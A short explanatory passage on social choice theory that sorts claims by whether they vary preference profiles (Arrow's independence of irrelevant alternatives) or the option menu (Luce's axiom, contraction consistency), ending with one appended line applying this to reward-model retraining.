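Which condition a claim is about depends on whether it varies the profile or the menu. If people change how they rank other options while the options stay the same, the claim is about Arrow's IIA. If the available options change while the chooser stays the same, it is about Luce's axiom or, for choices without randomness, contraction consistency. If nothing varies, as in a statement about a single majority cycle, the claim isn't about independence.

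A claim about adding or removing a response concerns variable-candidate IIA if the developer then retrains the reward model.
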